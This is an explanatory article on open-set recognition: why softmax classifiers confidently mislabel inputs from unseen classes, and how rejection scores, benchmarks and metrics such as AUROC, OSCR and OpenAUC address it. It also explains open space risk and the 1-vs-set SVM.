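# Open-set recognition: how classifiers reject classes they were never trained on

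## What is open-set recognition, and why does an ordinary classifier fail at it?

Open-set recognition is the task of sorting inputs into a fixed list of classes while rejecting inputs that belong to none of them. If engineers train an ordinary image classifier on photographs of cats, dogs and horses, then give it a photograph of a zebra, it can only return "cat", "dog" or "horse", all of which are wrong. It will most likely return "horse", and may give that label a probability above 90%. An open-set classifier can also return "reject", which is the correct output for the zebra. The difficulty is rejecting zebras without also rejecting horses.

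This classifier's known classes are cats, dogs and horses, which it was trained to recognise from labelled examples. Zebras are an unknown class because they appear at test time but are not among the known classes, even though people are familiar with them. Ordinary classification, also called closed-set classification, assumes that every input belongs to a known class. If that is true, forcing the classifier to choose one of the known classes does no harm.

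### How a zebra becomes a horse

*Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual processing in three steps. First, the main body of the network turns the image into a feature vector, a list of numbers that represents it just before the final layer. Training shapes these numbers to separate the known classes from one another. The animal classifier's training doesn't reward features that separate horses from zebras.

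Second, the final layer turns the feature vector into one raw score per known class, called a logit. The layer holds a list of weights for each class, multiplies the feature vector by those weights entry by entry, and adds up the products. Third, a function called softmax converts the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

probability of a class = e^(logit of that class) ÷ (sum of e^(logit) over all known classes)

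Say the zebra gets a logit of 3 for "horse", because it has hooves, a mane and a long face, and 0 for both "cat" and "dog". Since e³ is about 20.09 and e⁰ is 1, the probability of "horse" is 20.09 ÷ (20.09 + 1 + 1), or about 0.91. "Cat" and "dog" get about 0.045 each.

The 0.91 is the probability that the picture shows a horse, assuming it shows a cat, a dog or a horse, which is narrower than what the user wanted to know. The denominator has no term for any other animal. With three classes, the top probability cannot fall below one third, however poor the match, and in practice it is usually much higher. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute this to the exponential, which grows so fast that small differences between logits become large differences between probabilities, as when a gap of 3 between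 logits became odds of 20 to 1 in this example.

Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a clear photograph of a horse with logits of 9, 6 and 6 gets the same 0.91 as the zebra with 3, 0 and 0, even though the higher logits in this example indicate a stronger match. *A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition* (Sun and Dong, 2023) reports that other researchers traced part of the weakness of softmax scores to this property and got better rejection by using the logits themselves.

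The animal logits are invented, but the effect is easy to reproduce. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a small network on handwritten digits, then tested it on random noise and images of typeface characters. The network assigned its chosen digit an average probability of 91% for the noise and 92% for the characters.

In 1990 Matan and colleagues, working on handwritten characters, noted that softmax can give a class a high score even when its logit is barely active. Their remedy, described in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018), was to add a constant term, e^α, to the denominator. This term acts as a "none of the above" output with a fixed logit of α. With α set to 3, the zebra's probability of being a horse drops from 0.91 to 0.48, while the real horse with logits of 9, 6 and 6 stays at 0.91. The constant also changes training, because the loss is higher when the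 logits of the known classes are smaller than α.

### The task stated formally

*Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) defines the task using a set of known classes, C, and a set of unknown classes, U, with no class in both. Every training example has a label from C, but test inputs come from both C and U. For each test input, the system must return either a label in C or "reject".

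To choose between the two, the system computes a second quantity besides the label, the rejection score, which measures how well the input fits the known classes taken as a whole. A high score means that the input looks like something known (the name is a little unfortunate, since a high rejection score leads to acceptance). The system then compares the score, s(x), with a threshold, τ:

- if s(x) ≥ τ, it outputs the known class with the highest logit;
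- if s(x) < τ, it outputs "reject".

*A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026) applies this rule to recordings of the brain's electrical activity. It treats four types of epileptic seizure as known and four others as unknown. A type counted as known only if recordings from at least 12 people were available, and the rarer types served as the unknowns. Many real lists of known classes probably also depend on what data somebody could collect.

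The simplest rejection score is the highest softmax probability. This score can be far too high in absolute terms, as in the zebra example, and still rank inputs usefully. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that inputs from outside the training data tend to get lower top probabilities than correctly classified ones. When they paired a digit with a sample of random noise, the digit had the higher top probability about 90% of the time, compared with 85% when they paired it with a typeface character.

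The usefulness of such a ranking depends on where the threshold is set. Dhamija and colleagues trained a network on digits and tested it on handwritten characters from Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. Accepting a Devanagari character as a digit is a false acceptance, the error that open-set recognition is meant to prevent. With a threshold on the softmax probability that let through one Devanagari character in ten, the network still accepted and correctly labelled 90% of the digits. With a threshold that let through only one in a hundred, that share fell to 8%. The highest-scoring Devanagari characters scored as high as nearly all the digits, so no threshold could reject those characters without also rejecting nearly all the digits.

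A different score can sometimes separate known from unknown inputs when softmax probability cannot. The zebra and the horse with logits of 9, 6 and 6 both have a softmax probability of 0.91, so no threshold on that probability separates them. Their highest logits are 3 and 9, so a threshold between those values does. Real classes are seldom this easy to separate, and a zebra is hard for any score because it so closely resembles a known class. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) studied such near neighbours among bird species, aircraft models and everyday objects. It found that confident false acceptance is widespread among methods that compare a single score with a threshold, including recent ones.

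### Three reasons to withhold a label

An unknown class is only one reason a classifier might do better to give no answer, and the other reasons need different remedies.

An input may be ambiguous between known classes. A blurred photograph that could show a cat or a dog might get logits of 3, 3 and 0, which give probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Rejecting such inputs is usually called classification with a reject option, and *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces research on it back to at least 1970. Suppose a wrong label carries a penalty of 1, and a rejection, which sends the picture to a person, carries a penalty of 0.2. Accepting the top label has an expected penalty of one minus its probability, so the system should reject whenever the top probability is below 0.8. This rule sends the blurred photograph to a person but accepts the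 label given to the zebra, which has a probability of 0.91.

The rule fails on the zebra because it depends on the probabilities covering everything the picture could show. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, warn against confusing the classical reject option with open-set recognition, because the reject option still works under the closed-set assumption. Hendrickx and colleagues, however, use "reject option" for both problems and distinguish ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection, which is for inputs too dissimilar to anything in the training set. The difference affects how to fix the system. More photographs of cats and dogs will not settle a picture that is blurred beyond recognition, whereas a few hundred labelled zebra photographs would make the zebra a known class.

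The third reason for a low score is that a known class appears in an unfamiliar form, such as a charcoal sketch of a horse given to a network trained on photographs. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) calls a change in how inputs look "covariate shift" and a change in which classes appear "semantic shift". Open-set recognition deals with semantic shift, so the right output for the sketch is "horse" and a rejection counts as a mistake, even if a cautious operator might accept it. Out-of-distribution detection, in its broad sense, covers both kinds of shift. The blurred cat, the sketched horse and, with luck, a zebra can all fall below the same threshold, so a single rejection score does not reveal which of the three reasons caused a low value.

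### Why an "other" class is not enough

Adding a fourth class called "other" and filling it with pictures of other things doesn't fully solve the problem, because the supply of things outside the known classes is unlimited and "other" can hold only a small sample of them. In *Toward Open Set Recognition*, Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013) quote Zhou and Huang on this point: "each negative example is negative in its own way." Dhamija and colleagues divide the unknown classes in two. Known unknowns, also called background or garbage classes, are classes that the system need not name but for which training examples are available. Unknown unknowns are all the remaining classes, and examples of them appear only at test time. If the engineers fill "other" with cows, cars and trees, those become known unknowns, but the zebra is still an unknown unknown.

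(Geng and colleagues add a further category, "unknown known" classes, for which there are no training examples but there is a description. A system that had the information that a zebra looks like a striped horse could in principle name one at first sight. That is the aim of a separate field, zero-shot learning.)

Bisgin and colleagues tested how well an "other" class trained on the first kind of unknown works on the second. In one of their tests on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the known classes were some breeds of dog, the background classes were other breeds, and the unknown unknowns were other four-legged animals. One of their measures was the chance that a random image from a known class outscores a random image from outside the known classes, where 0.5 is guessing. Training with an "other" class raised this figure from 0.70 to 0.86 for new photographs of the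 background breeds, but for the other animals it went from 0.77 to 0.76. Two further tests with different divisions of ImageNet gave the same pattern, with gains of 0.18 and 0.10 on background classes and of about 0.01 on unknown unknowns.

An "other" class can sometimes help a classifier reject more than the known unknowns. In the digit experiment, Dhamija and colleagues also trained a network with handwritten Latin letters as a background class. With 1% of Devanagari characters accepted as digits, the share of digits accepted and correctly labelled rose from 8% to 75%, even though the training set contained no Devanagari. Presumably Latin letters are similar enough to other handwriting to stand in for it. The benefit depends on how well the designers anticipate what the classifier will encounter. In the same set-up, training with small photographs of animals and vehicles as background did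 not help the network reject letters, although training with letters did help it reject the photographs.

Dhamija and colleagues also see a limitation in using a separate "other" output, which requires the network to gather all unknown inputs into one region of the feature space, whatever they look like. A zebra's features place it near the horses, and training on a few thousand pictures of cars and trees as "other" doesn't teach the network to move it into that region.

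### Where the problem comes from, and one place where it matters now

The phrase "open set" comes from the evaluation of face recognition. A system that compares a face with a gallery of enrolled people must also handle faces that are not in the gallery. Phillips and colleagues described an operating threshold that a score must reach to count as a match. Scheirer and colleagues later adopted the phrase and gave the first formal definition of the problem, as a trade-off between errors on the training data and what they called open space risk, the risk of labelling regions far from any training example. Their two motivating uses were face verification, where anyone other than the claimed person is a possible impostor, and object recognition, where a biologist may care about a single species of fish but the camera also records others.

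Both uses are still current. *Controlled Evaluation of Hybrid Multi-Face Recognition Pipelines for Real-Time Occluded Face Recognition* (2026) tested face recognition on small devices. One system, with its threshold set at 0.60, rejected 1,052 of 1,100 images of people it had not enrolled. Two other systems rejected all 1,100, but a system can achieve that by rejecting enrolled people as well.

Automatic cameras take far too many pictures of plankton, the drifting organisms at the base of marine food webs, for anyone to sort by hand. The pictures also include air bubbles, fish eggs and species missing from the training set. *Open-Set Plankton Recognition* (Kareinen, Skyttä and colleagues, 2025) tested five versions of three open-set methods on 24,123 images of zooplankton (the animal part of the plankton) and assorted particles from the Baltic Sea. Each test was repeated five times with different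 classes held out as unknown. With rejection switched off, every version labelled more than 95% of the known images correctly. With a single rejection threshold for all classes, the versions rejected between 64% and 76% of the unknown images on average and gave the rest the name of a known class. The results varied widely with the choice of held-out classes, with a standard deviation of 17 to 19 percentage points. These conditions were favourable because the researchers had tuned the threshold on data that included examples of unknown classes.

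Ecologists mostly want to know how many of each organism the water contains. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition* that the unknown organisms a classifier accepts as known are concentrated in a few groups, so the errors inflate the counts for those groups instead of cancelling out. Raising the threshold to reject more aggressively mainly led to undercounts of the known groups on all three of their datasets.

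## How is open-set recognition tested and scored?

To test an open-set classifier, researchers need inputs that belong to none of its known classes but whose true class they can check. They usually take a labelled dataset, leave some of its classes out of training, and add them back at test time as the unknowns. The plankton researchers did this with images from a real survey. Most work on new methods uses a handful of much simpler image collections.

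### The standard small benchmarks

According to Vaze and colleagues, the usual benchmarks go back to *Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images*, by Neal, Olson and colleagues. Three use datasets with ten classes, six known and four unknown: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers in street photographs) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles). Two more, CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50, take four known classes from CIFAR-10 and either 10 or 50 unknown classes from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. *Difficulty-Aware Simulator for Open Set Recognition* (2022) uses airplane, automobile, ship and truck as the four known classes. The last benchmark, TinyImageNet, has 200 ImageNet classes, of which 20 are known and 180 unknown. Its images are 64 pixels square, while those in the other benchmarks are at most 32.

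Results depend on which classes are unknown. A CIFAR-10 split with cats known and dogs unknown is probably harder than one with all six animals known and the four vehicles unknown. Researchers therefore draw five random splits, train a network on each, and report the average. Results vary widely on TinyImageNet, where *OpenAUC* (2022) reports spreads of 3 to 5 percentage points around its averages, although its best method beat the best earlier one by only 1.6 points. A small gap can still be real if it recurs on every split, but a comparison of methods tested on different splits is weak evidence that one is better. Splits can differ even within one paper. *Difficulty-Aware Simulator for Open Set Recognition* uses one set for its F-measure results and another for AUROC.

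### Measures that look only at the rejection score

Suppose a test set has four known inputs, with rejection scores of 9, 7, 6 and 3, and four unknown inputs, with scores of 8, 4, 2 and 1. The classifier gives the right label to every known input except the one that scores 6.

AUROC, the most common measure, is the chance that a random known input outscores a random unknown one. With four known and four unknown inputs, there are 16 pairs to compare. The known input with a score of 9 ranks above all four unknown inputs, those with 7 and 6 rank above three each, and the one with 3 ranks above two. That makes 12 of the 16 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect ranking gives 1. Many papers multiply the AUROC by 100 and report it in points.

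AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of known inputs that the system accepts (the true positive rate) against the share of unknown inputs that it accepts (the false positive rate), as the threshold falls from a level so high that the system rejects everything. The area under the curve equals the probability calculated from pairs of known and unknown inputs. Because each rate has its own denominator, a test set with ten times as many unknown inputs gives the same AUROC if their scores are distributed the same way.

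Another common measure, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, uses a single point on this curve. It is the share of unknown inputs that the system accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of the known inputs, so lower is better. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a collection of benchmarks and code for comparing detection methods, reports this measure. With only four known inputs, reaching 95% means accepting all four, so the threshold has to drop to 3. That also lets in the unknown inputs with scores of 8 and 4, a false positive rate of 50%. The result depends heavily on the lowest-scoring known inputs. If the known input with a score of 3 had scored 5, the rate would have been 25%.

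Both measures use only the rejection scores. The classifier could call every horse a cat and keep its AUROC of 0.75.

### The F-measure

Scheirer and colleagues considered the F-measure most appropriate for open-set problems. It does take labels into account, but it needs a threshold. Precision is the share of the labels given out that are right, and recall is the share of known inputs that receive the right label. The F-measure combines them:

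F = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

With a threshold of 5, the example system gives labels to the inputs with scores of 9, 8, 7 and 6. Two of the four labels are right, so precision is 0.5. Two of the four known inputs get the right label, so recall is also 0.5, and so is F.

With rejection switched off, the system labels all eight inputs and gets three right, for a precision of 3/8 and a recall of 3/4, and F is again exactly 0.5. By this measure, a system that rejects three of the four unknown inputs is no better than one that rejects none. *OpenAUC* proves more generally that if a system has at least as many wrong labels as correct rejections, there is another system with the same F-measure that accepts every unknown input.

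The version that Sun and Dong describe avoids the tie by treating "unknown" as one more class and averaging precision and recall over all the classes, including that one. A system that never rejects then scores zero on the extra class. The score still depends on the mix of known and unknown inputs. If the example had ten times as many unknown inputs with the same scores, F at a threshold of 5, computed over the known classes, would fall from 0.5 to 0.24, although the system treats each kind of input as before. Researchers can choose the mix in a test set, but they seldom know what mix a deployed system will meet.

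### Putting labels and rejection on one curve

Dhamija and colleagues introduced the open-set classification rate curve, or OSCR, in 2018, adapting it from a curve used to evaluate face recognition. Its horizontal axis is the same false positive rate as before. Its vertical axis is the correct classification rate, which counts a known input only if the system both accepts it and labels it correctly:

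- correct classification rate = known inputs accepted with the right label ÷ all known inputs
- false positive rate = unknown inputs accepted ÷ all unknown inputs

In the example, the mislabelled input with a score of 6 never counts towards the vertical axis. As the threshold falls, the curve takes these values:

| Threshold | Correct classification rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1/4 | 0 |
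| 8 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 7 | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 3/4 | 1 |

The area under the curve is made up of four strips, each 1/4 wide, with heights of 1/4, 2/4, 3/4 and 3/4, so the total is 9/16, or about 0.56. At the right-hand end the system rejects nothing, so the curve's height there is the closed-set accuracy, 0.75. The curve never falls from left to right, so the area cannot exceed closed-set accuracy, as *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (2026) points out.

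The area of 0.56 equals the accuracy of 0.75 times the AUROC of 0.75 only by coincidence. If the mislabelled input swaps scores with the lowest-scoring correctly labelled input, so that the mistake has a score of 3, the area under the OSCR curve rises to 10/16, or 0.63. If the mistake has the top score of 9 instead, the area falls to 8/16, or 0.50. Accuracy and AUROC stay at 0.75 in both cases, so reporting them together does not reveal the difference. The area is larger when the classifier's own mistakes have low scores, because a threshold then removes them together with the unknown inputs.

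AUROC and OSCR can rank the same two methods differently. Vaze and colleagues trained a network on TinyImageNet and compared the highest logit with the highest softmax probability as rejection scores. The logit gave the better AUROC (69.6 against 68.9), but softmax gave the larger OSCR area (51.4 against 50.7), probably because softmax probability is low for ambiguous inputs, which a classifier tends to mislabel. The gaps are small, but the choice between these two scores comes up in almost every open-set system.

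The OSCR curve also depends only on the order of the scores. Researchers had earlier compared systems by plotting accuracy against the confidence threshold. Dhamija and colleagues squared the probabilities from one group of networks, which changes neither the predicted labels nor the ranking. This improved the networks' results on the older plot but did not change their OSCR curve.

### What OpenAUC adds

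OpenAUC, the measure that the paper *OpenAUC* is named after, is the area under a slightly generalised OSCR curve, calculated by counting pairs of one known and one unknown input. A pair counts only if the known input is labelled correctly and outscores the unknown one. In the example, the correctly labelled inputs with scores of 9, 7 and 3 outscore 4, 3 and 2 unknown inputs, which gives 9/16 without drawing a curve. OpenAUC is therefore the chance that the system labels a random known input correctly and ranks it above a random unknown one.

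The pair count works with any rejection score, including one from a separate part of the network, whereas Dhamija and colleagues' definition uses the probability of the predicted class. Researchers can also adapt the pair count for training. The count changes in whole steps, so the usual training methods can't optimize it directly. *OpenAUC* therefore replaces the comparison of scores with a smooth penalty that grows when an unknown input scores too close to a known one or above it. The penalty applies only to pairs in which the known input already has the right label. To stand in for unknown inputs, the method blends the internal features of two images from different known classes.

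### One number or one operating point?

The area under a curve averages performance over all thresholds, but a system in use has only one. *GHOST* (2025) raises this objection to both AUROC and the area under the OSCR curve. Two systems with the same area can suit different users. Suppose two of the three correctly labelled inputs in the example outscore all four unknown inputs and the third outscores only one. The pairs come to 4 + 4 + 1 = 9, so the area is again 0.56, and a user who tolerates no false acceptances can still have half of the known inputs labelled. If each of the three instead outscores all but the highest-scoring unknown input, the pairs come to 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 and the area is the same, but this user gets no labels.

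Real curves cross too. Dhamija and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and used house numbers as the unknown inputs. They compared a network that had an extra "other" class with one that they had trained by their own method, which teaches the network to give background images small feature vectors. The share of known images accepted and correctly labelled was:

| House numbers accepted | With an "other" class | Their method |
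|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30.2% | 33.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 48.0% | 50.7% |
| 1 in 10 | 69.8% | 68.9% |

The better choice changes twice as the user tolerates more false acceptances. For this reason, some researchers report the correct classification rate at a stated false positive rate. *SmoothOperator* (2026), which deals with classes that look much alike, uses 5%. This is the reverse of the measure at 95% true positives, because it fixes the error rate on unknown inputs and measures what share of known inputs are still classified correctly. It suits applications where false acceptance is the more serious mistake.

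Low false positive rates are hard to measure. Measuring a rate of 1 in 10,000 requires at least 10,000 unknown inputs, so Dhamija and colleagues had to leave that entry blank for a test with 4,500. Bisgin and colleagues also point out that some methods give many inputs, including unknown ones, a probability indistinguishable from 1. No threshold can separate inputs that share the maximum score, so the OSCR curve stops before it reaches the low rates, and part of the area under it is missing. Researchers usually draw the curve's horizontal axis on a logarithmic scale to make the low rates visible.

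*OpenAUC* acknowledges that its own measure has the same weakness. In self-driving, only the part of the curve with few false acceptances matters, so the paper suggests using the area under that part alone, though this is harder to train on.

*Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* also reports operational open-set accuracy, the share of all test inputs, known and unknown, that the system handles correctly at a threshold fixed beforehand on separate data. With a threshold of 5, the example system handles five of eight inputs correctly, compared with three of eight if it never rejects. With ten times as many known inputs, never rejecting does better, getting 30 of 44 right compared with 23 for the threshold of 5. If unknown inputs are that rare in actual use and all errors are equally harmful, it is sensible to accept everything. The measure misleads only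 when the test mix differs from the real one or when false acceptances do more harm than other errors.

### Openness, and why it is a poor guide to difficulty

A score of 90 on an easy benchmark may be less impressive than 80 on a hard one, so researchers also want a measure of the problem itself. Scheirer and colleagues proposed openness:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes ÷ (testing classes + target classes))

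Target classes are those the system must identify, and testing classes include both known and unknown classes. TinyImageNet has 20 training classes, 200 testing classes and 20 target classes, so its openness is 1 − √(2 × 20 ÷ (200 + 20)), or about 57%. When there are no unknown classes, the three counts are equal and openness is zero. The square root makes openness rise more slowly as unknown classes are added. Without it, TinyImageNet would have an openness of 82%, leaving little room to distinguish it from problems with thousands of unknown classes.

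*C2AE* (2019) gives the openness of each standard benchmark. The table lists these values alongside the AUROC that Vaze and colleagues obtained with a well-trained ordinary classifier, using the highest logit as the rejection score.

| Benchmark | Known classes | Unknown classes | Openness | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6 | 4 | 13% | 99.3 |
| SVHN | 6 | 4 | 13% | 97.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 4 | 13% | 93.6 |
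| CIFAR+10 | 4 | 10 | 33% | 97.9 |
| CIFAR+50 | 4 | 50 | 63% | 96.5 |
| TinyImageNet | 20 | 180 | 57% | 83.0 |

The classifier did better on CIFAR+50, the most open problem in the table, than on CIFAR-10, one of the least open. Openness depends only on the number of classes, not on what they look like. A classifier trained on airplanes, automobiles, ships and trucks has little trouble rejecting bees and porcupines, whereas the random CIFAR-10 splits often make some animals known and similar ones unknown. The benchmarks also differ in other ways, including the number of known classes, so the table alone cannot show how much similarity matters.

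### The Semantic Shift Benchmark

Vaze and colleagues built a larger set of tests to control similarity directly. Their more basic complaint about the small benchmarks was that a few very different classes do not establish what counts as a new class. For example, if a classifier is trained only on Labradors and British Shorthair cats, a poodle is unknown if the classes are breeds but known if they are dogs and cats, and two examples are too few to show which is meant. A classifier trained on 100 bird species has a much better basis for treating another species as new.

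The Semantic Shift Benchmark has four parts, and each divides its unknown classes by how closely they resemble the known ones. The number of classes in each group is:

| Dataset | Known | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 1,000 | – | 1,000 |
| CUB (birds) | 100 | 32 | 34 | 34 |
| Stanford Cars | 98 | 76 | – | 22 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 50 | 20 | 17 | 13 |

Vaze and colleagues built Easy and Hard sets of unknown classes from ImageNet, which arranges its classes in a tree, with "elephant" below "mammal" and "mammal" below "animal". The known classes are the 1,000 that researchers normally use, and the unknown ones come from a larger version of the dataset with about 11,000. The distance between two classes is the length of the path between them in the tree. For each candidate unknown class, they added up its distances to all 1,000 known classes, then selected 1,000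 classes with high totals as Easy and 1,000 with low totals as Hard. The total is a rough guide, since a class that is very similar to one known class could still count as distant if it is far from the other 999.

For birds, Vaze and colleagues instead judged each unknown species by its nearest known species. The dataset lists how often each of 312 visual attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast, appears in images of each species. They scaled these lists to the same length as vectors, then measured the similarity of two species by multiplying their lists entry by entry and adding up the products. An unknown species is Hard if its similarity to the nearest known species is high. They tried a million random choices of the 100 known species and kept the one that produced the most difficult unknown groups.

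Aircraft labels already form a hierarchy of manufacturer, family and variant. A Hard unknown class shares a family with a known class, as the Airbus A330-200 does with the A330-300. A Medium class shares only the manufacturer, and an Easy class shares neither. Car class names give the make, model, type and year. The Hard group includes cars that differ from a known class only in the year, while Easy cars share only the make. Vaze and colleagues call the car groups the most troublesome to define, because cars with similar names do not always look similar. They merged the Medium car group into Hard after finding the two about equally close to the known classes.

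Researchers using the benchmark also need to consider what the network was trained on before. They usually start a bird or car classifier from a network already trained on ImageNet, but ImageNet includes some of the same classes, so the network may already have been trained on a supposedly unknown bird. Vaze and colleagues instead started from a network trained without labels on photographs of places.

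On ImageNet, AUROC was 5 to 6 points lower with the Hard unknown classes than with the Easy ones for both methods tested. Each group contains 1,000 classes, so openness is 18% for both. In a separate test with randomly drawn unknown classes, increasing their number from 1,000 to 10,000 raised openness from 18% to 59% but lowered AUROC by only about 0.6 points.

The small effect is expected from the definition of AUROC. If every unknown class contributes the same number of images, the overall AUROC is the average of the per-class AUROCs, so adding more classes of the same kind changes it only by chance. The F-measure falls, however, because ten times as many unknown images cause ten times as many false acceptances, which lowers precision. Openness therefore makes more sense alongside the F-measure, which Scheirer and colleagues favoured, than alongside AUROC, which most later papers report.

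## Why should a classifier refuse to label regions far from its training data?

Openness depends on the number of unknown classes, but not on where their inputs fall in the feature space. To account for location, Scheirer and colleagues used open space risk, which measures how much of the region a classifier assigns to a class has no training data nearby.

They worked with support vector machines (SVMs), which were standard image classifiers before deep networks. A linear SVM separates two groups of feature vectors with a flat boundary, which is a line for two features, a plane for three, and a hyperplane in general. Training picks the boundary that leaves the widest gap, or margin, between the groups. To handle several classes, engineers often train one SVM per class, using that class as the positive examples and all the others as the negatives.

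### A label that covers half of space

A linear SVM computes the score w·x + b, where x is the feature vector, w is a list of weights and b is a constant called the bias. It accepts every input with a score above zero. These inputs form a half-space, the infinite region on one side of the boundary. The training examples occupy only a finite part of it, so for any distance you choose, nearly all of the accepted region is farther than that from every example.

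In an illustration by Scheirer and colleagues, a classifier learns to separate dogs from frogs and birds. A raccoon's features lie beyond the dogs, on the side away from the frogs and birds. Nothing limits the "dog" label in that direction, so the classifier labels the raccoon a dog. Because the score grows with distance from the decision boundary, the raccoon scores higher than the dogs, and any minimum score high enough to reject the raccoon would reject the dogs too.

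The final layer of a neural network is linear too, so tripling every number in the zebra's feature vector changes the logits from 3, 0 and 0 to 9, 0 and 0. The probability of "horse" then rises from 0.91 to 0.9998.

A wide margin makes sense between two known groups, where it leaves room for new examples that differ a little from the old ones. But far from all the groups, the training data give no reason to prefer any label. Scheirer and colleagues appeal to the principle of indifference, a rule in probability theory that treats all alternatives as equally likely when there is no reason to favour one. The alternatives include the unknown classes, so a classifier isn't justified in confidently labelling an example in this region "dog".

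### Open space risk

Scheirer and colleagues turned this argument into a ratio:

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx ÷ ∫_S f(x) dx

The function f(x) is 1 where the classifier accepts an input as belonging to the class and 0 elsewhere. O is open space, the region far from the known data, and S is a large ball that contains both the positive training examples and the open space under consideration. Each integral is a volume, and the ratio is the fraction of the accepted region in S that is open space. The ball keeps the volumes finite even when the classifier accepts a half-space, which has infinite volume.

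Suppose there are two features, the positive examples fill a disc of radius 1, and the large ball is a disc of radius 10. Everything outside the data disc counts as open space. A linear SVM's boundary passes through the centre of the large disc, with the data disc just on the positive side. The SVM therefore accepts half of the large disc, an area of 50π, and the data disc covers π of that. Its open space risk is 49π ÷ 50π, or 0.98.

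A second classifier accepts only a disc of radius 2 centred on the data. Its accepted area is 4π, of which 3π is open, so its risk is 0.75. Both classifiers accept all the training data.

A low open space risk is not enough, because the classifier also has to recognise its class. Scheirer and colleagues define open-set recognition as finding the function f that minimises

R_O(f) + λ R_E(f)

where R_E is the empirical risk, a measure of error on the training data, and λ sets its weight. They used the inverse of the F-measure as the empirical risk and set λ to 1 in their experiments. The definition also allows hard limits on training errors, such as a maximum rate of false acceptances for a face-verification system.

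The objective depends heavily on which functions are allowed for f. With no restriction, a classifier could accept only a tiny ball around each positive training example. It would make no training errors and have almost no open space risk, but it would reject nearly every new dog. Scheirer and colleagues therefore minimise over a restricted set of functions. Their first algorithm allows only functions that accept the region between two parallel planes.

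### The 1-vs-set machine

The 1-vs-set machine starts from a linear SVM and adds a second plane, parallel to the first, on the far side of the positive examples. It accepts only inputs between the two planes, a region called a slab. The second plane can exclude the raccoon, and moving the first plane closer to the dogs can exclude unknown animals that fall just inside the original boundary.

Computing the volume ratio may be impractical for real features, so Scheirer and colleagues replaced it with a formula based on the slab's width:

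slab risk = (slab width ÷ data width) + (data width ÷ slab width) + penalties near the two planes

Data width is how far apart the planes must be to enclose all the positive training examples. The first term grows as the slab widens, and the second grows as it narrows. Ignoring the penalties, a slab of exactly the data width has a risk of 1 + 1 = 2, while one twice or half as wide has a risk of 2.5.

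Training proceeds as follows:

1. Train an ordinary linear SVM and compute its score for every training example.
2. Keep the SVM's own boundary as the near plane, and put the far plane at the highest score of any positive example.
3. Move each plane inward or outward, one training example's score at a time, as long as this lowers the slab risk plus the weighted empirical risk.
4. Adjust the planes' final positions between neighbouring scores, using two settings called pressures.

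The user chooses a separate pressure for each plane. Negative examples are more likely to lie close to the near plane, while new positive examples are more likely to fall slightly beyond the far one. Results were typically better when the near plane ended up closer to the positive examples than the SVM's boundary was and the far plane moved outward.

For their object-recognition tests, Scheirer and colleagues took the training images and the positive test images from Caltech 256, a collection of 256 object classes. They took the negative test images from ImageNet, so the classifiers had to reject images from outside Caltech 256's limited selection of negatives. But any trait common to the Caltech images could still have helped the classifiers, because the positive test images shared it and the negative ones might not have. The smaller test used each of 88 classes in turn as the positive class.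 The classifier trained on 70 positive images and 14 images from each of five other classes, then was tested on 30 positive images and 435 negative ones. In the larger test, with 212 classes, it trained on 30 positive images and five from each of six other classes, then was tested on 30 positive images and 6,330 negative ones.

The 1-vs-set machine had a significantly higher F-measure than linear SVMs in all but one comparison. The version trained with negative examples also beat SVMs with curved boundaries in all but one comparison. Another version, built on an SVM that uses only positive examples, did better than the version with negatives on 27 of the 88 classes.

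In another test with 88 classes, the researchers varied the number of negative classes used for training. With only three negative classes, the 1-vs-set machine made 8,129 fewer false acceptances than the linear SVM and 10,377 fewer than the curved one. These totals cover all 88 classes, and testing each class once on 435 negative images takes 38,280 tests. The reduction relative to the linear SVM was therefore at most about 21% of the negative tests, and less if the totals cover several passes.

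The face tests used Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of photographs of public figures. The 12 people with at least 50 photographs each were the known classes, and up to 82 others served as impostors. Without impostors, the 1-vs-set machine and the linear SVM had similarly high F-measures. As the number of impostors grew, the 1-vs-set machine's F-measure became much higher than the SVM's, and the difference was significant in every test that included impostors.

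Adding impostors to a test automatically lowers the F-measure somewhat, but both methods were tested on the same impostors, so the gap between their scores is informative. The gap doesn't show how much the second plane contributed, because the 1-vs-set machine also moved the first one. Scheirer and colleagues found that moving the far plane alone changed the F-measure in the object tests, and that moving it too far outward could lower the score.

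### Why a slab is still unbounded

A slab has a limit in only one direction. In the two-feature example, it is an infinitely long strip, and an input can move any distance along it without reaching either plane. One of the image descriptions in the object tests had 3,780 features, so a slab limited one direction and left 3,779 unlimited. *Collective decision for open set recognition* (2018) also criticizes the slab for taking up infinite space, even though it lowers open space risk.

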